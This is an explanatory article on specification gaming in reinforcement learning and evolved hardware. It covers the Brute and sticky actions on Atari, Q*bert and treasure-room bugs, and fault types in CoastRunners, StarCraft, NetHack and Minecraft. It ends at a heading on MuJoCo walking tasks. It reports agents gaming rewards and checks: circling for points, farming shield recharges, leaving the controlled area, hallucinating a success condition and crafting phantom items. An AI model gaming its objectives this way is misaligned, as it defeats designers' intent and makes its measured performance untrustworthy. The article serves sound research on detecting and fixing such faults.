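Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering. If the computer reloaded the circuit, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off. But it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, perhaps because the original order left a particular charge on the board. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change an oscillator's frequency by as much as 30%.

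Bird and Layzell saw some value in this sensitivity. They were interested in how evolution produces new senses, and argued that a simulation practically cannot show this because the programmer has to decide beforehand which outside influences can affect the device. A programmer simulating ten transistors would not have thought to include radio emissions from the computer across the room. They knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensors in a similar way, a dish of iron salt solution in which the cybernetician Gordon Pask grew metal threads in 1958. Pask rewarded useful growth with more current, and in about half a day the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

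Their argument also explains why testing on real hardware did not prevent specification gaming. A physical circuit can exploit anything in the room that affects it, whereas a simulated circuit can exploit only what its programmers included, intentionally or by mistake. Physical exploits were also harder to reproduce. Sims could replay a simulated swimmer's exploit exactly, but another laboratory could not recreate the radio signals and stray charges around Layzell's board.

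### Attempts to make evolved circuits portable

As a remedy, Thompson proposed in his 1996 paper to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate production batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages, and to score it on its performance across all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so the tests would take no longer. Thompson was hopeful but not certain that this would work, since the tests could never cover every combination of conditions. By 1998 he had developed the idea into an apparatus called the Evolvatron, and he continued the work with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

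Another approach is to evolve the circuit again when conditions change, much as Thompson's circuit evolved again after he moved it across the chip. Researchers developing electronics for space missions used this method to restore a programmable chip's functions at temperatures up to 280 °C. The method does not produce a design that works everywhere, but a spacecraft may not need one.

Thompson's experiment also became difficult to repeat because Xilinx stopped making the chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, explain that the XC6200 series was unusual because its maker published what each configuration bit did. Manufacturers later kept this information secret, and this kind of research largely stopped until outsiders worked out the configuration format of another chip, the Lattice iCE40.

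Whitley and colleagues first loaded one hand-designed oscillator onto four supposedly identical iCE40 chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a difference of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and tried it on three others. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. After being refrigerated at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start working.

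Whitley and colleagues' oscillator met its target without pulsing regularly. The score compared the number of pulses in one second with the desired number and did not reward even spacing. The best circuit held a high voltage that dipped at irregular intervals, and each recovery from a dip counted as a pulse. The total matched the target during the scored test, but later measurements were off by as much as 100 Hz. Layzell's test had rewarded steadiness, but it lasted only 2 milliseconds.

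Other groups have had more success repeating Thompson's method than reusing an evolved circuit. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a new tone discriminator, evolved on an iCE40 FPGA by mapping the layout of Thompson's chip onto it. The system could load over 130 times more circuits per second than earlier ones. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser version of his experiment that used a physical material instead of an FPGA, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Some attempts succeeded and others failed.

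According to Whitley and colleagues, most researchers and companies that evolve circuits now do so in simulation because they need designs that other people can reproduce and manufacturers can put on any device. Whitley and colleagues think this wastes physical effects that evolution could use.

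## Atari games: memorised action sequences and the Q*bert bug

An emulated Atari game takes no input except the player's joystick movements, so the same movements produce the same game every time. Nobody could repeat Layzell's results exactly, because his circuits could pick up anything in the room. This repeatability made Atari games a convenient benchmark, but it also meant that an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of movements, without learning to respond to the screen. Other agents found bugs in the games.

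### Why the emulator is deterministic

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and three colleagues introduced in 2013, lets a learning agent play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. It runs the games on Stella, an emulator of the console. The agent receives the screen image, chooses one of 18 joystick actions, and gets the points it scores as reward. The games run at 60 frames per second, and most agents hold each action for four or five frames. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates from the screen image how much reward each action will eventually bring. In 2015 it reached human level in a large share of the games.

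Machado, Bellemare and colleagues write in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that the ALE is attractive partly because independent developers made its games for human players, so researchers could not bias the tasks towards their own algorithms. This doesn't guarantee that the score measures good play. In some games an agent can get the highest score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what a human would regard as the goal.

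The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so what happens next in a game depends only on its current state and the joystick. Resetting a game can leave different values in the console's timers, registers and memory, but the ALE's developers chose to remove these differences so that a game always starts from the same state. The ALE is therefore deterministic, and an agent can succeed in it with an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions that does not depend on what the agent observes.

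### The Brute

Some of the same researchers wrote an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this. It stores a tree of every game it has played. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is a history, the complete list of actions and screens up to that point. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to try an action only once from a given node to know what it does there. After each game it works back from the last node to the root and updates the value of every action it took:

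value of action a after history h = reward for a + value of the best known action after that

Untried actions count as minus infinity, so an action's value is the highest total that any recorded game earned after it. If one game earned 300 points after the agent moved left at step 100, and another, identical until then, earned 250 after it moved right, the Brute will move left next time. It never has to recognise an enemy or a bullet on the screen, because it replays the best sequence it has found, with an occasional random action to look for something better. These random actions become rarer at nodes it has visited often, which are mostly near the start, so more of the search goes into the later parts of the game.

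Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2015 that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues tested it on five games under a different protocol, in which each algorithm played for 50 million frames and was scored on the average of its last 100 episodes. They compared it with DQN and with Sarsa(λ), an older learning algorithm that used hand-designed descriptions of the screen. The Brute scored highest on two of the five games. It scored about twice as much as the others on Space Invaders but only 1.1 points on Freeway, where both others scored 32.

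### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted a kind of randomness that would defeat memorised sequences without making the games much harder for an agent that watches the screen. Their solution, sticky actions, operates between the agent and the emulator, so the games themselves stay the same. If the agent chooses action a at time t, the emulator executes

Aₜ = a, with probability 1 − ς

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁, with probability ς

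where Aₜ₋₁ is the action it executed on the previous frame and ς is the stickiness. The draw is repeated on every frame, so a new action starts exactly k frames late with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς). (The paper prints this formula with the two probabilities swapped.) At a stickiness of 0.25 the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

An action can be delayed only when it differs from the previous one, because otherwise repeating the previous action changes nothing. A sequence with ten changes of action therefore runs exactly on time with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. With 50 changes, the probability is less than one in a million. A late action is often harmless, but it can alter where an enemy goes or whether a shot hits. After that, the rest of the memorised sequence no longer fits the game, whereas an agent that watches the screen can adjust.

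Machado and colleagues then trained all three algorithms again at a stickiness of 0.25. These are the average scores without and with sticky actions:

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
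| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost more than 60% of its score on every game, even though this version counted how often each action led to each result and averaged over them. The averaging couldn't help much, because the chance of reaching the same history twice shrinks exponentially with the history's length. DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. Machado and colleagues reasonably conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute, although Sarsa(λ) lost almost a fifth of its score on Asterix and on Space Invaders.

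An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, described by Machado and colleagues, suggests that the Brute was an extreme case of a more general problem. Hausknecht and Stone evolved neural networks to play 61 Atari games. Networks that had evolved to memorise did better than networks evolved with some randomness when the games were deterministic, but much worse when the test included even mild randomness.

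### Other ways to prevent memorising

The DQN experiments had used a simpler safeguard. Each test game began with a random number of "no-ops", up to 30, during which the agent did nothing. The wait shifts the game's timers, so a single memorised sequence no longer works. But the game is still deterministic after that, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. In Freeway, the wait has no effect. Another group started games from points in a human player's game, which tests the agent in more varied situations, but play from each starting point is still deterministic. Starting partway through also makes scores harder to compare, since an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer score the full 21 points.

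Other methods add randomness throughout the game. One occasionally replaces the agent's action with a random one. This can be too harsh in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the edge. Sticky actions are less harsh because an agent approaching the edge can release the joystick early, and the old action will probably have ended by the time the agent lands. OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of environments, made each action last a random number of frames, but the agent can't react until the action ends.

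Asynchronous play comes closest to the real world because the game doesn't wait for the agent, and messages between the two take an unpredictable time to arrive, as they do with physical robots. Machado and colleagues say that this discourages agents from relying on determinism, but "lacks reproducibility across platforms and hardware". A fast enough connection also makes the game deterministic again. With sticky actions, a computer generates the delays, so another laboratory can reproduce them from the same random seed (the number that starts the random sequence), but the agent still can't predict when they will come.

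### Two exploits in Q*bert

Machado and colleagues also warned that random starts still let agents exploit bugs that need perfect timing, and gave Q*bert as an example, citing a personal communication from Ziyu Wang. A year later, *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) described two exploits in that game.

The University of Freiburg team tested whether a basic evolution strategy from the 1970s could compete with a more specialised one from OpenAI. The basic strategy starts from one neural network with about 1.7 million parameters. In each round it makes 798 randomly altered copies and plays one game with each. It then averages the alterations of the 50 best, giving more weight to the higher scorers. Training took 10 hours on 400 processors.

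Two of their choices probably made the exploits easier to find. They let each episode continue after the agent lost a life, so that it could learn strategies lasting several lives. They also left the rewards at their full size, whereas DQN had treated every positive reward as 1. The full-size rewards led the agent in Alien to pick up an item that made it invincible and wait where enemies appeared, to collect the large rewards for destroying them. It did not react when the invincibility ran out.

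In the first exploit, the agent scored some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too, which earned enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeated the cycle. As with the flipped Lego brick, the score rewarded behaviour its designers had not intended, and no bug was involved.

The second exploit did use a bug. The agent completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly 1 million before the time limit, but the game did not advance to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. They noticed both exploits by watching the agents play and report no attempt to fix the game.

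The same network could not always trigger the bug. They tested it in 30 games, each with up to 30 no-ops at the start, and 22 of the games ended with a low score. The mean was 263,242 and the standard deviation 433,050. These odd figures are what one would expect from two very different groups of games. If a share p of the games score S and the rest score L, then

mean = pS + (1 − p)L

standard deviation = (S − L)√(p(1 − p))

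With p = 8/30, the square root of p(1 − p) is 0.442, so a standard deviation of 433,050 implies that the two groups were about 979,000 points apart. Given the mean, the successes would have averaged roughly 981,000 points and the failures 2,000. No game scored near the mean, and the median game would have been a failure. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so a laboratory that repeated the experiment once might never have seen the bug.

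The results also show that the no-ops were a weak safeguard. The team saved networks within the first two hours of training and tested six of them on Q*bert, three from each evolution strategy. Each network got the same score in all 30 of its games, so the random wait evidently made no difference. The network that found the bug was more sensitive to timing, and sticky actions might have made its exploit even less reliable, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not test this.

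### Go-Explore

Most researchers treated determinism as a flaw in the benchmark, but a team at Uber AI Labs deliberately used it to try to solve Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. The best previous algorithm averaged 11,347 points. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, November 2018) reported an average above 400,000 and a best score above 2 million.

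The first of Go-Explore's two phases builds an archive of situations in the game. In the simplest version, the program shrinks each screen to a greyscale image of 11 by 8 pixels and groups screens that look the same at this size into one entry, called a cell. The program picks a cell, restores the emulator to the state saved there, and takes 100 random actions. It then adds any new cells to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. If it reaches an existing cell by a route that is shorter or scores more, it replaces the old route. This phase uses no neural network and produces an open-loop sequence of actions. The program solved the first level 45 times faster by restoring saved states than by replaying the actions.

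The second phase trains a neural network to play from the screen, using the best sequences as demonstrations. The agent starts near the end of a demonstration and learns to match the demonstration's score from there. The starting point then moves back in stages until the agent can play the whole game. The team added random no-ops so that the network could not rely on a fixed sequence. The scores in the headline came from a version that defined cells by the character's position, room, level and keys. The version that used only the shrunken screen averaged 35,410.

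The next day, Alex Irpan, who had collected examples of specification gaming, raised several objections in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* (Irpan, 2018). He pointed out that Uber had tested its agents with no-ops only, but compared them with a record set under sticky actions. He thought this would be easy to fix, and was more concerned about training. Both phases restored the game to chosen states, which gives an agent a large advantage over algorithms that must start from the beginning. In his view, most reinforcement learning benchmarks matter only as practice for other tasks, and many of those tasks don't allow such resets.

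Irpan also doubted that a solution from a deterministic game could always be adapted to a random one. He imagined an archery game with a tiny target worth 100 points and a wider one worth 50. In still air, a perfect archer aims at the tiny target. If wind reduced the chance of a hit to 10% for the tiny target and 80% for the wide one, the average scores would be 10 and 40. But an algorithm that had learned in still air would already have chosen the tiny target, and its second phase would then try to learn to hit it reliably, which the wind would make impossible. He compared Go-Explore with a 2017 system for Ms. Pac-Man, which saved the moves that completed each level and replayed them when the level came up again. That system scored about 1 million points with the saved moves and about 25,000 without them.

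The Uber team replied in two updates to the announcement. They had not known that researchers were moving from no-ops to sticky actions. When they added sticky actions to the second phase and to the test, the average score fell from 469,209 to 281,264 for the version with extra game knowledge, and from 35,410 to 33,836 for the version without it. Both scores were still far above the previous record, which settled the first objection. Lehman, Clune and Stanley also argued that a robot's final policy has to cope with randomness, but that randomness need not be present throughout training if a simulator is available. They accepted that some agents must learn directly in the real world, and proposed a separate benchmark for each case.

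Later results give each side some support. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) applied Go-Explore to 11 difficult games, with sticky actions in the second phase. The final networks matched or beat the first phase's average score in eight games, so Irpan's archery problem can't be common in Atari. They did worse in the other three, and on Gravitar the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588. The archery problem may explain this, or the network may have learned less well.

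The same paper tested a version that did not restore saved states. This version trained a network to return to each cell by playing, so it dealt with randomness from the start. With extra game knowledge, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, over eight times the previous record of 11,618. The version that restored saved states averaged 1,731,645. Go-Explore can therefore work without restoring saved states, but its highest scores depended heavily on doing so. More training might have narrowed the gap, since the lower score was still rising when the run ended.

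Go-Explore also found a bug that players call the "treasure room curse". The treasure room comes at the end of a level, and the game normally moves the player out after a short time. But a particular sequence of actions keeps the player there indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) ran Go-Explore's first phase 100 times using the shrunken screen. It solved the first level in 57 runs, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring sequence used the bug. The team removed every such sequence before training the networks, to keep the bug from inflating their scores. They could do this because they knew about the bug and could recognise it in the recorded games.

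### Checking a published score by replay

Determinism also lets readers check a published score. Repeating the training takes a lot of computation, and the same code can produce a different neural network on another machine. Müller-Brockhausen (2025), in *Exploring the synergies between transfer in reinforcement learning and procedural content generation*, proposes that researchers publish a "minimal trace" containing the environment's settings, the random seed and the list of actions. Anyone with the same environment can then replay the actions and regenerate every screen and reward without repeating the training. Online leaderboards for the racing game TrackMania already use replays this way.

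Storing only the actions saves space because an Atari screen takes up about 100,000 bytes, while an action is a single number. For 1 million steps of Pong, a full record took up about 94 gigabytes and the minimal trace about 8 megabytes. Training took 5,319 seconds, and replaying the trace took 321 seconds. In most of the environments tested, including Atari games, every replay matched the original. The exception was BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, where rounding errors made 5 replays in 100 differ. The method also works with random environments if their randomness comes from a recorded seed, so it can still be used with sticky actions.

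Müller-Brockhausen acknowledges that a replay cannot show where the actions came from. A person could have written them by hand, or another algorithm could have found them. A sequence from the Brute would pass the check, and so would one of the million-point games from Freiburg. To find out whether an agent can really play, a reader needs to run the trained network in unrecorded games.

### Atari protocols in 2025 and 2026

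No organisation enforces rules for Atari experiments, so the protocol depends on convention and software defaults. In 2017, Machado and colleagues recommended a stickiness of 0.25 and ending episodes only when the game is over. They also advised reporting the average score during training, at set points up to 200 million frames. The older practice of selecting the best network found during training hides how unstable learning can be. In their experiments, the agents could choose from all 18 actions and received no information about how many lives they had left.

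*Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), Google's research software, soon adopted part of this, turning sticky actions on by default and ending episodes at game over. The published versions of its four agents, including DQN, had used neither setting. On Seaquest, C51 was well ahead of the other agents under the published settings, but IQN led under the new ones. Several other settings changed at the same time, so sticky actions may not have been the only cause. By 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues were calling tests randomised only by no-ops "deprecated" and leaving their results out of the list of records.

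Atari experiments still used different settings in 2025. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found that two popular libraries end an episode when the agent loses a life, while two others wait until the game is over. This choice alone can greatly affect scores. Most libraries also offer the agent only the actions that do something in each game, and experiments range from 400,000 to 200 million frames. Castro considers sticky actions most effective against open-loop policies when combined with random no-ops. Many researchers regard the benchmark as saturated because agents already exceed human scores after less than two hours of play. Castro argues that it is still useful for studying why algorithms work, provided that researchers state every setting.

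Some papers from 2026 follow the 2017 recommendations closely. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tests an agent on ten difficult games with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives. It uses five runs of 200 million frames per game and reports the average score over the last tenth of training. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) also uses sticky actions, on 57 games, but with three runs of 10 million steps each. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), a study of how parts of a neural network stop responding during training, uses a stickiness of 0.25 in some runs and no stickiness in others.

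## Scoring and control faults in CoastRunners, StarCraft II, NetHack and Minecraft

The million-point exploit in Q*bert relied on a bug in the game. But researchers have to add code of their own before an agent can train on a game, and that code can fail too. Four parts of a game environment can be at fault:

- The reward fails when it pays for something other than what the designer wants.
- The rules are whatever the game itself allows, including its bugs.
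- The wrapper carries observations and actions between the game and the learning algorithm. It fails when the agent no longer controls what the designer thinks it controls.
- The success check is the code that decides whether the agent has reached a goal. It can look for the right thing and still be fooled.

Success checks are easy to confuse with rewards because passing a check usually triggers a reward. Designers fix a faulty reward by choosing a new target, and a faulty check by testing more accurately for the existing one.

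### CoastRunners

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The game gives no points directly for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write that they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. They used the score as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

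The CoastRunners agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

The reward was at fault here. The targets reappeared as the game's rules intended, and the wrapper passed on the correct score. However, the layout of the course mattered too. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have circled if the targets had stood elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon, so a designer cannot judge a reward without looking at the environment around it. (They call CoastRunners an Atari game from the Arcade Learning Environment, but OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software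 for training agents on many kinds of games.)

In their post for DeepMind (2020), Krakovna and colleagues treat the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. They add that shaping rewards can do this if they are not "potential-based". A potential-based reward starts from a function Φ that measures how promising each state is, such as the distance covered along the track. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

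F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When an agent adds up these rewards over an episode of T steps, discounting each one, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The route between the two states makes no difference. With γ = 1, a boat that returns to its starting point has earned zero, however many laps it made. In CoastRunners, hitting the targets added reward on every lap, and none was subtracted.

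OpenAI suggested three remedies but did not report a repaired version. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge its episodes during training. It could also learn from many racing games that finishing is usually the goal, although OpenAI warned that an agent might carry over the wrong lesson from them.

### Two exploits in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

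*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI controls the other side. A battle ends when one army is dead, and the agents lose if time runs out first. Researchers compare algorithms by the share of battles they win, but the agents usually train on a shaped reward that gives points for dealing damage, killing enemy units and winning.

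Some enemy units are Protoss, a race with shields. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight version of the benchmark, explains that attackers must bring a unit's shield down to zero before they can hurt the unit itself, and that the shield regenerates after a period without damage. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. When they could have killed a Protoss unit, they let its shield recover and then damaged it again, earning the damage reward each time. *JaxMARL* (2023), which includes another simplified version of the benchmark, gives the delay as 10 seconds out of combat and describes a recharge within one battle as unlikely. That is probably right for ordinary fighting, but agents that earn more reward when a shield recharges can learn to stop attacking until it does.

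As in CoastRunners, the reward was at fault and the rules worked as intended. Dharna and colleagues report that the team patched the exploit but do not describe the patch. The reward in the released code is odd in this respect. According to *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on exploration by teams of agents, the default reward adds the change in enemy health and shields to the bonus for kills, and then takes the absolute value so that the reward is never negative. Suppose that a shield loses 50 points and later recovers them, and that nothing else happens in those steps:

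| How the code counts the change | Shield loses 50 | Shield regains 50 | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | +50 | 0 | +50 |
| Damage minus recovery | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Absolute value | +50 | +50 | +100 |

If the reward subtracts an enemy's recovery, agents gain nothing extra by letting the enemy recover and damaging it again. A potential-based reward would have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling for points for the same reason. If the reward uses the absolute value of the change in health, agents gain twice as much from each recovery as when recovery is ignored. *UneVEn* suggests that this can harm learning, because agents may earn reward when an enemy's health rises, and reports better results on some maps with a reward that subtracts recovery. *JaxMARL*'s version avoids the problem by giving Protoss units extra health in place of shields.

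The second exploit came from a fault in the wrapper. The units left the area where the agents controlled them, and StarCraft II's built-in AI fought for them. Jakob Foerster, another member of the SMAC team, recalls that the rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well until the team looked at the agents' behaviour. The agents had learned only to leave the area, but the built-in AI was good enough to win the battles, so the reward correctly registered a win.

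The win rate would have helped to expose the first exploit, because a team that kept recharging shields until time ran out would have earned a high reward despite many defeats. It would not have helped with the second, since teams that handed their units to the built-in AI actually won, and their win rate would have risen along with their reward.

Dharna and colleagues are inconsistent about which exploit came first. In their section on shields, they write that the agents broke out of the simulator after the team patched the shield exploit. But Foerster places the escape in "the first experiments", which used no reward shaping. Without shaping, agents earn nothing for damage, so they have no reason to recharge shields. The escape therefore probably came first. Foerster also took part in the work, whereas the opposite order comes from the linking text, not from Samvelyan's own words. The 2019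 paper's description of the environment mentions neither exploit.

The team repaired the wrapper by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. An idle StarCraft II unit normally fires back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues also replaced the agents' units with copies that never do this, and left the enemy's units unchanged. They say they wanted the agents to discover tactics for themselves, so they may have decided on this change separately from the repair.

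*SMAC* asks researchers not to alter the maps, the game's settings or the enemy's difficulty, so that results stay comparable. But the game's publisher also changes the game, and the software page from WhiRL, the Oxford laboratory that maintains the benchmark, warns that performance is not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II. The scripted opponents also have weaknesses. *JaxMARL* notes that the one in SMACv2, the benchmark's successor, wavers between two enemies at similar distances, which agents can exploit.

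### NetHack's hallucinated Oracle

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze, newly generated for each game, and return to the surface. Since almost no agent gets that far, researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which counts kills, gold and descents. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring entrants in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

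Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, found another side effect of training an agent on the score. Each NetHack player starts with a pet, which helps by fighting monsters. The agent killed its pet in 99.4% of games, because this earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill.

Their own method, Motif, adds a second reward that comes from a language model. Llama 2, a model from Meta, read 500,000 pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and chose the one in each pair that suggested better play. A small neural network then learned to give each message a number that agreed with those choices. During the game, a message earns

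message reward = r ÷ N³

where r is the network's number and N counts how often the message has appeared in that game. Messages in the lower half of the ranking earn nothing. A good message therefore pays in full the first time, an eighth the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. The agent trains on a weighted sum of this and the ordinary reward for the task.

In the Oracle task, the agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Motif succeeded in about 30% of games according to its paper, although Dharna and colleagues give 40%. But Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent and saw that it almost never left the first level.

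Instead, the agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent then approached a monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

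This time the fault was in the success check, which looked for a character beside the agent that appeared to be the Oracle but did not test whether the agent was hallucinating. The reward had the right target, and hallucination is a normal part of the game.

Klissarov and colleagues repaired the check in a version called "oracle-sober", which counts a success only when the agent is not hallucinating. Motif could still solve the task, though less often. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) still uses the original Oracle task. It notes that agents can solve the task by reward hacking, but includes it "for completeness" as a hard problem with a rare reward. A success rate on the original task doesn't show whether an agent went down the dungeon or ate a mold.

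### Whether a stronger explorer found the exploit

Earlier algorithms had not discovered the hallucination trick. According to Dharna and colleagues, the Motif team suggested that the language model's knowledge helped their agent explore better and so reach rarer parts of the game.

Several results fit this. An agent trained on the task reward alone never found the trick. Neither did three established methods that reward agents for reaching unfamiliar states, and none of them made meaningful progress on the task. Motif also reached the Oracle, real or hallucinated, much more consistently when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had judged the messages than when the 13-billion or 7-billion version had.

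These comparisons show that an agent needs some ability to earn anything in this task, but not that a stronger explorer is more likely to cheat, because the weaker agents also failed to do the task as intended. The comparison of model sizes has the same limitation because it measured how often the agent succeeded, not how it succeeded.

Another experiment changed only the instructions to Llama 2. The new prompt meant nearly the same as the old one, but asked the model to comment on uncertainty and used the word "message" instead of "description". The agent trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to find the Oracle. It used the same learning algorithm and language model as before, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the new route. The new wording changed which events earned reward, and this changed where the agent went.

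The reward from the original prompt may also have led the agent to the mold quite directly. Its highest-scoring messages include several announcing a kill and two asking whether to eat a corpse. Repeated messages quickly earn less, so killing an unfamiliar monster earns more reward than killing another newt. An agent that collects such messages is likely to eat a yellow mold sooner or later, and the 50-point reward can then reinforce what follows. This is an inference from the list of messages, and the team did not test it.

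Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", where two rewards that produce acceptable behaviour separately produce bad behaviour together. That describes what they observed, but the task reward was already faulty. Any agent that hallucinated the Oracle would have received it, although an agent trained on that reward alone never learned to hallucinate the Oracle.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the team's suggestion, that a weak agent's failure to find an exploit is poor evidence that the environment has none. Determining how capability affects specification gaming in general requires controlled comparisons, which other researchers have since made.

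### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent at OpenAI to play with a mouse and keyboard, as people do. They first trained a foundation model to imitate about 70,000 hours of online videos, then trained it further with reinforcement learning to obtain a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes.

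The agent earned reward for each item on the way to its goal. The reward was 1 for a crafting table (which a player needs to make most tools), 1 for a wooden pickaxe, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe. Most items earned reward only up to a limit, so the agent could not keep earning it by making more tables.

Dharna and colleagues describe how the agent avoided this work. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid has filled, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player spends no materials and cannot use the item, but the reward code counted it as real and rewarded the agent for it.

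A bug in the game's rules displayed items that did not exist, and the success check accepted what the inventory showed. The game registered no crafting event for these items, so a check that required one for every crafted item would have caught them. Dharna and colleagues do not report that the team made this change.

A phantom table pays the same as a real one at first, but it leads nowhere. If V is the reward available from later items, and q is the average share of it that the agent would go on to collect with a real table, then

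value of a phantom table = 1

value of a real table = 1 + qV

The items that require a working table, from the wooden pickaxe to the iron pickaxe, are worth 20 points in total. An agent that collected 10% of those points would value a working table at 3 points. An agent that almost never gets beyond the table collects almost none of them, so it values a working table only slightly more than one that doesn't work and may settle for whichever is easier to get.

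This helps to explain why a second version of the agent avoided the trap. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the foundation model further on videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1", which show the first minutes of a game. These videos were already in the original collection, so the model got more practice at the opening but no new material. The resulting "early-game model" made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many wooden planks as the foundation model. It was therefore more likely to start by crafting properly and then learn what it could do with a real table.

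The training method also held the agent close to its starting behaviour. In place of the usual bonus for trying varied actions, Baker and colleagues added a penalty

penalty = ρ × KL(original policy, current policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the current policy's choices differ from those of the model it started from. The weight ρ began at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% per round, to about 0.027 after 4,000 rounds. The habits the agent had learned from videos thus had most influence early in training, when it had yet to collect the later rewards. Without the penalty, the early-game model learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

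The researchers hypothesize that the early-game model's better habits kept it from phantom crafting, but their published results fit only part of their account. Dharna and colleagues write that an agent starting from the foundation model failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. Baker and colleagues report that such an agent learned everything up to furnaces and mining iron ore, which takes a working stone pickaxe. They attribute its failure to smelt the ore to the very low chance that the foundation model would try. The phantom crafting may have occurred in other runs, perhaps earlier ones.

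The agent that started from the early-game model obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players with the same goal. The diamonds are good evidence that the agent really crafted iron pickaxes, because a phantom one could not have mined them.

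## Simulated walking robots and the changing versions of a benchmark

Researchers who train simulated walking robots write the whole task themselves, whereas NetHack and Minecraft came with rules written for human players. The task includes a termination condition, which ends an episode early, usually because the robot has fallen. The best-known walking tasks run on the MuJoCo physics engine. OpenAI included them in its Gym collection in 2016, and the Farama Foundation now maintains them in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Hundreds of papers have used them, so an unwanted gait or a change in the code can affect many published results.

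### How the tasks score a gait

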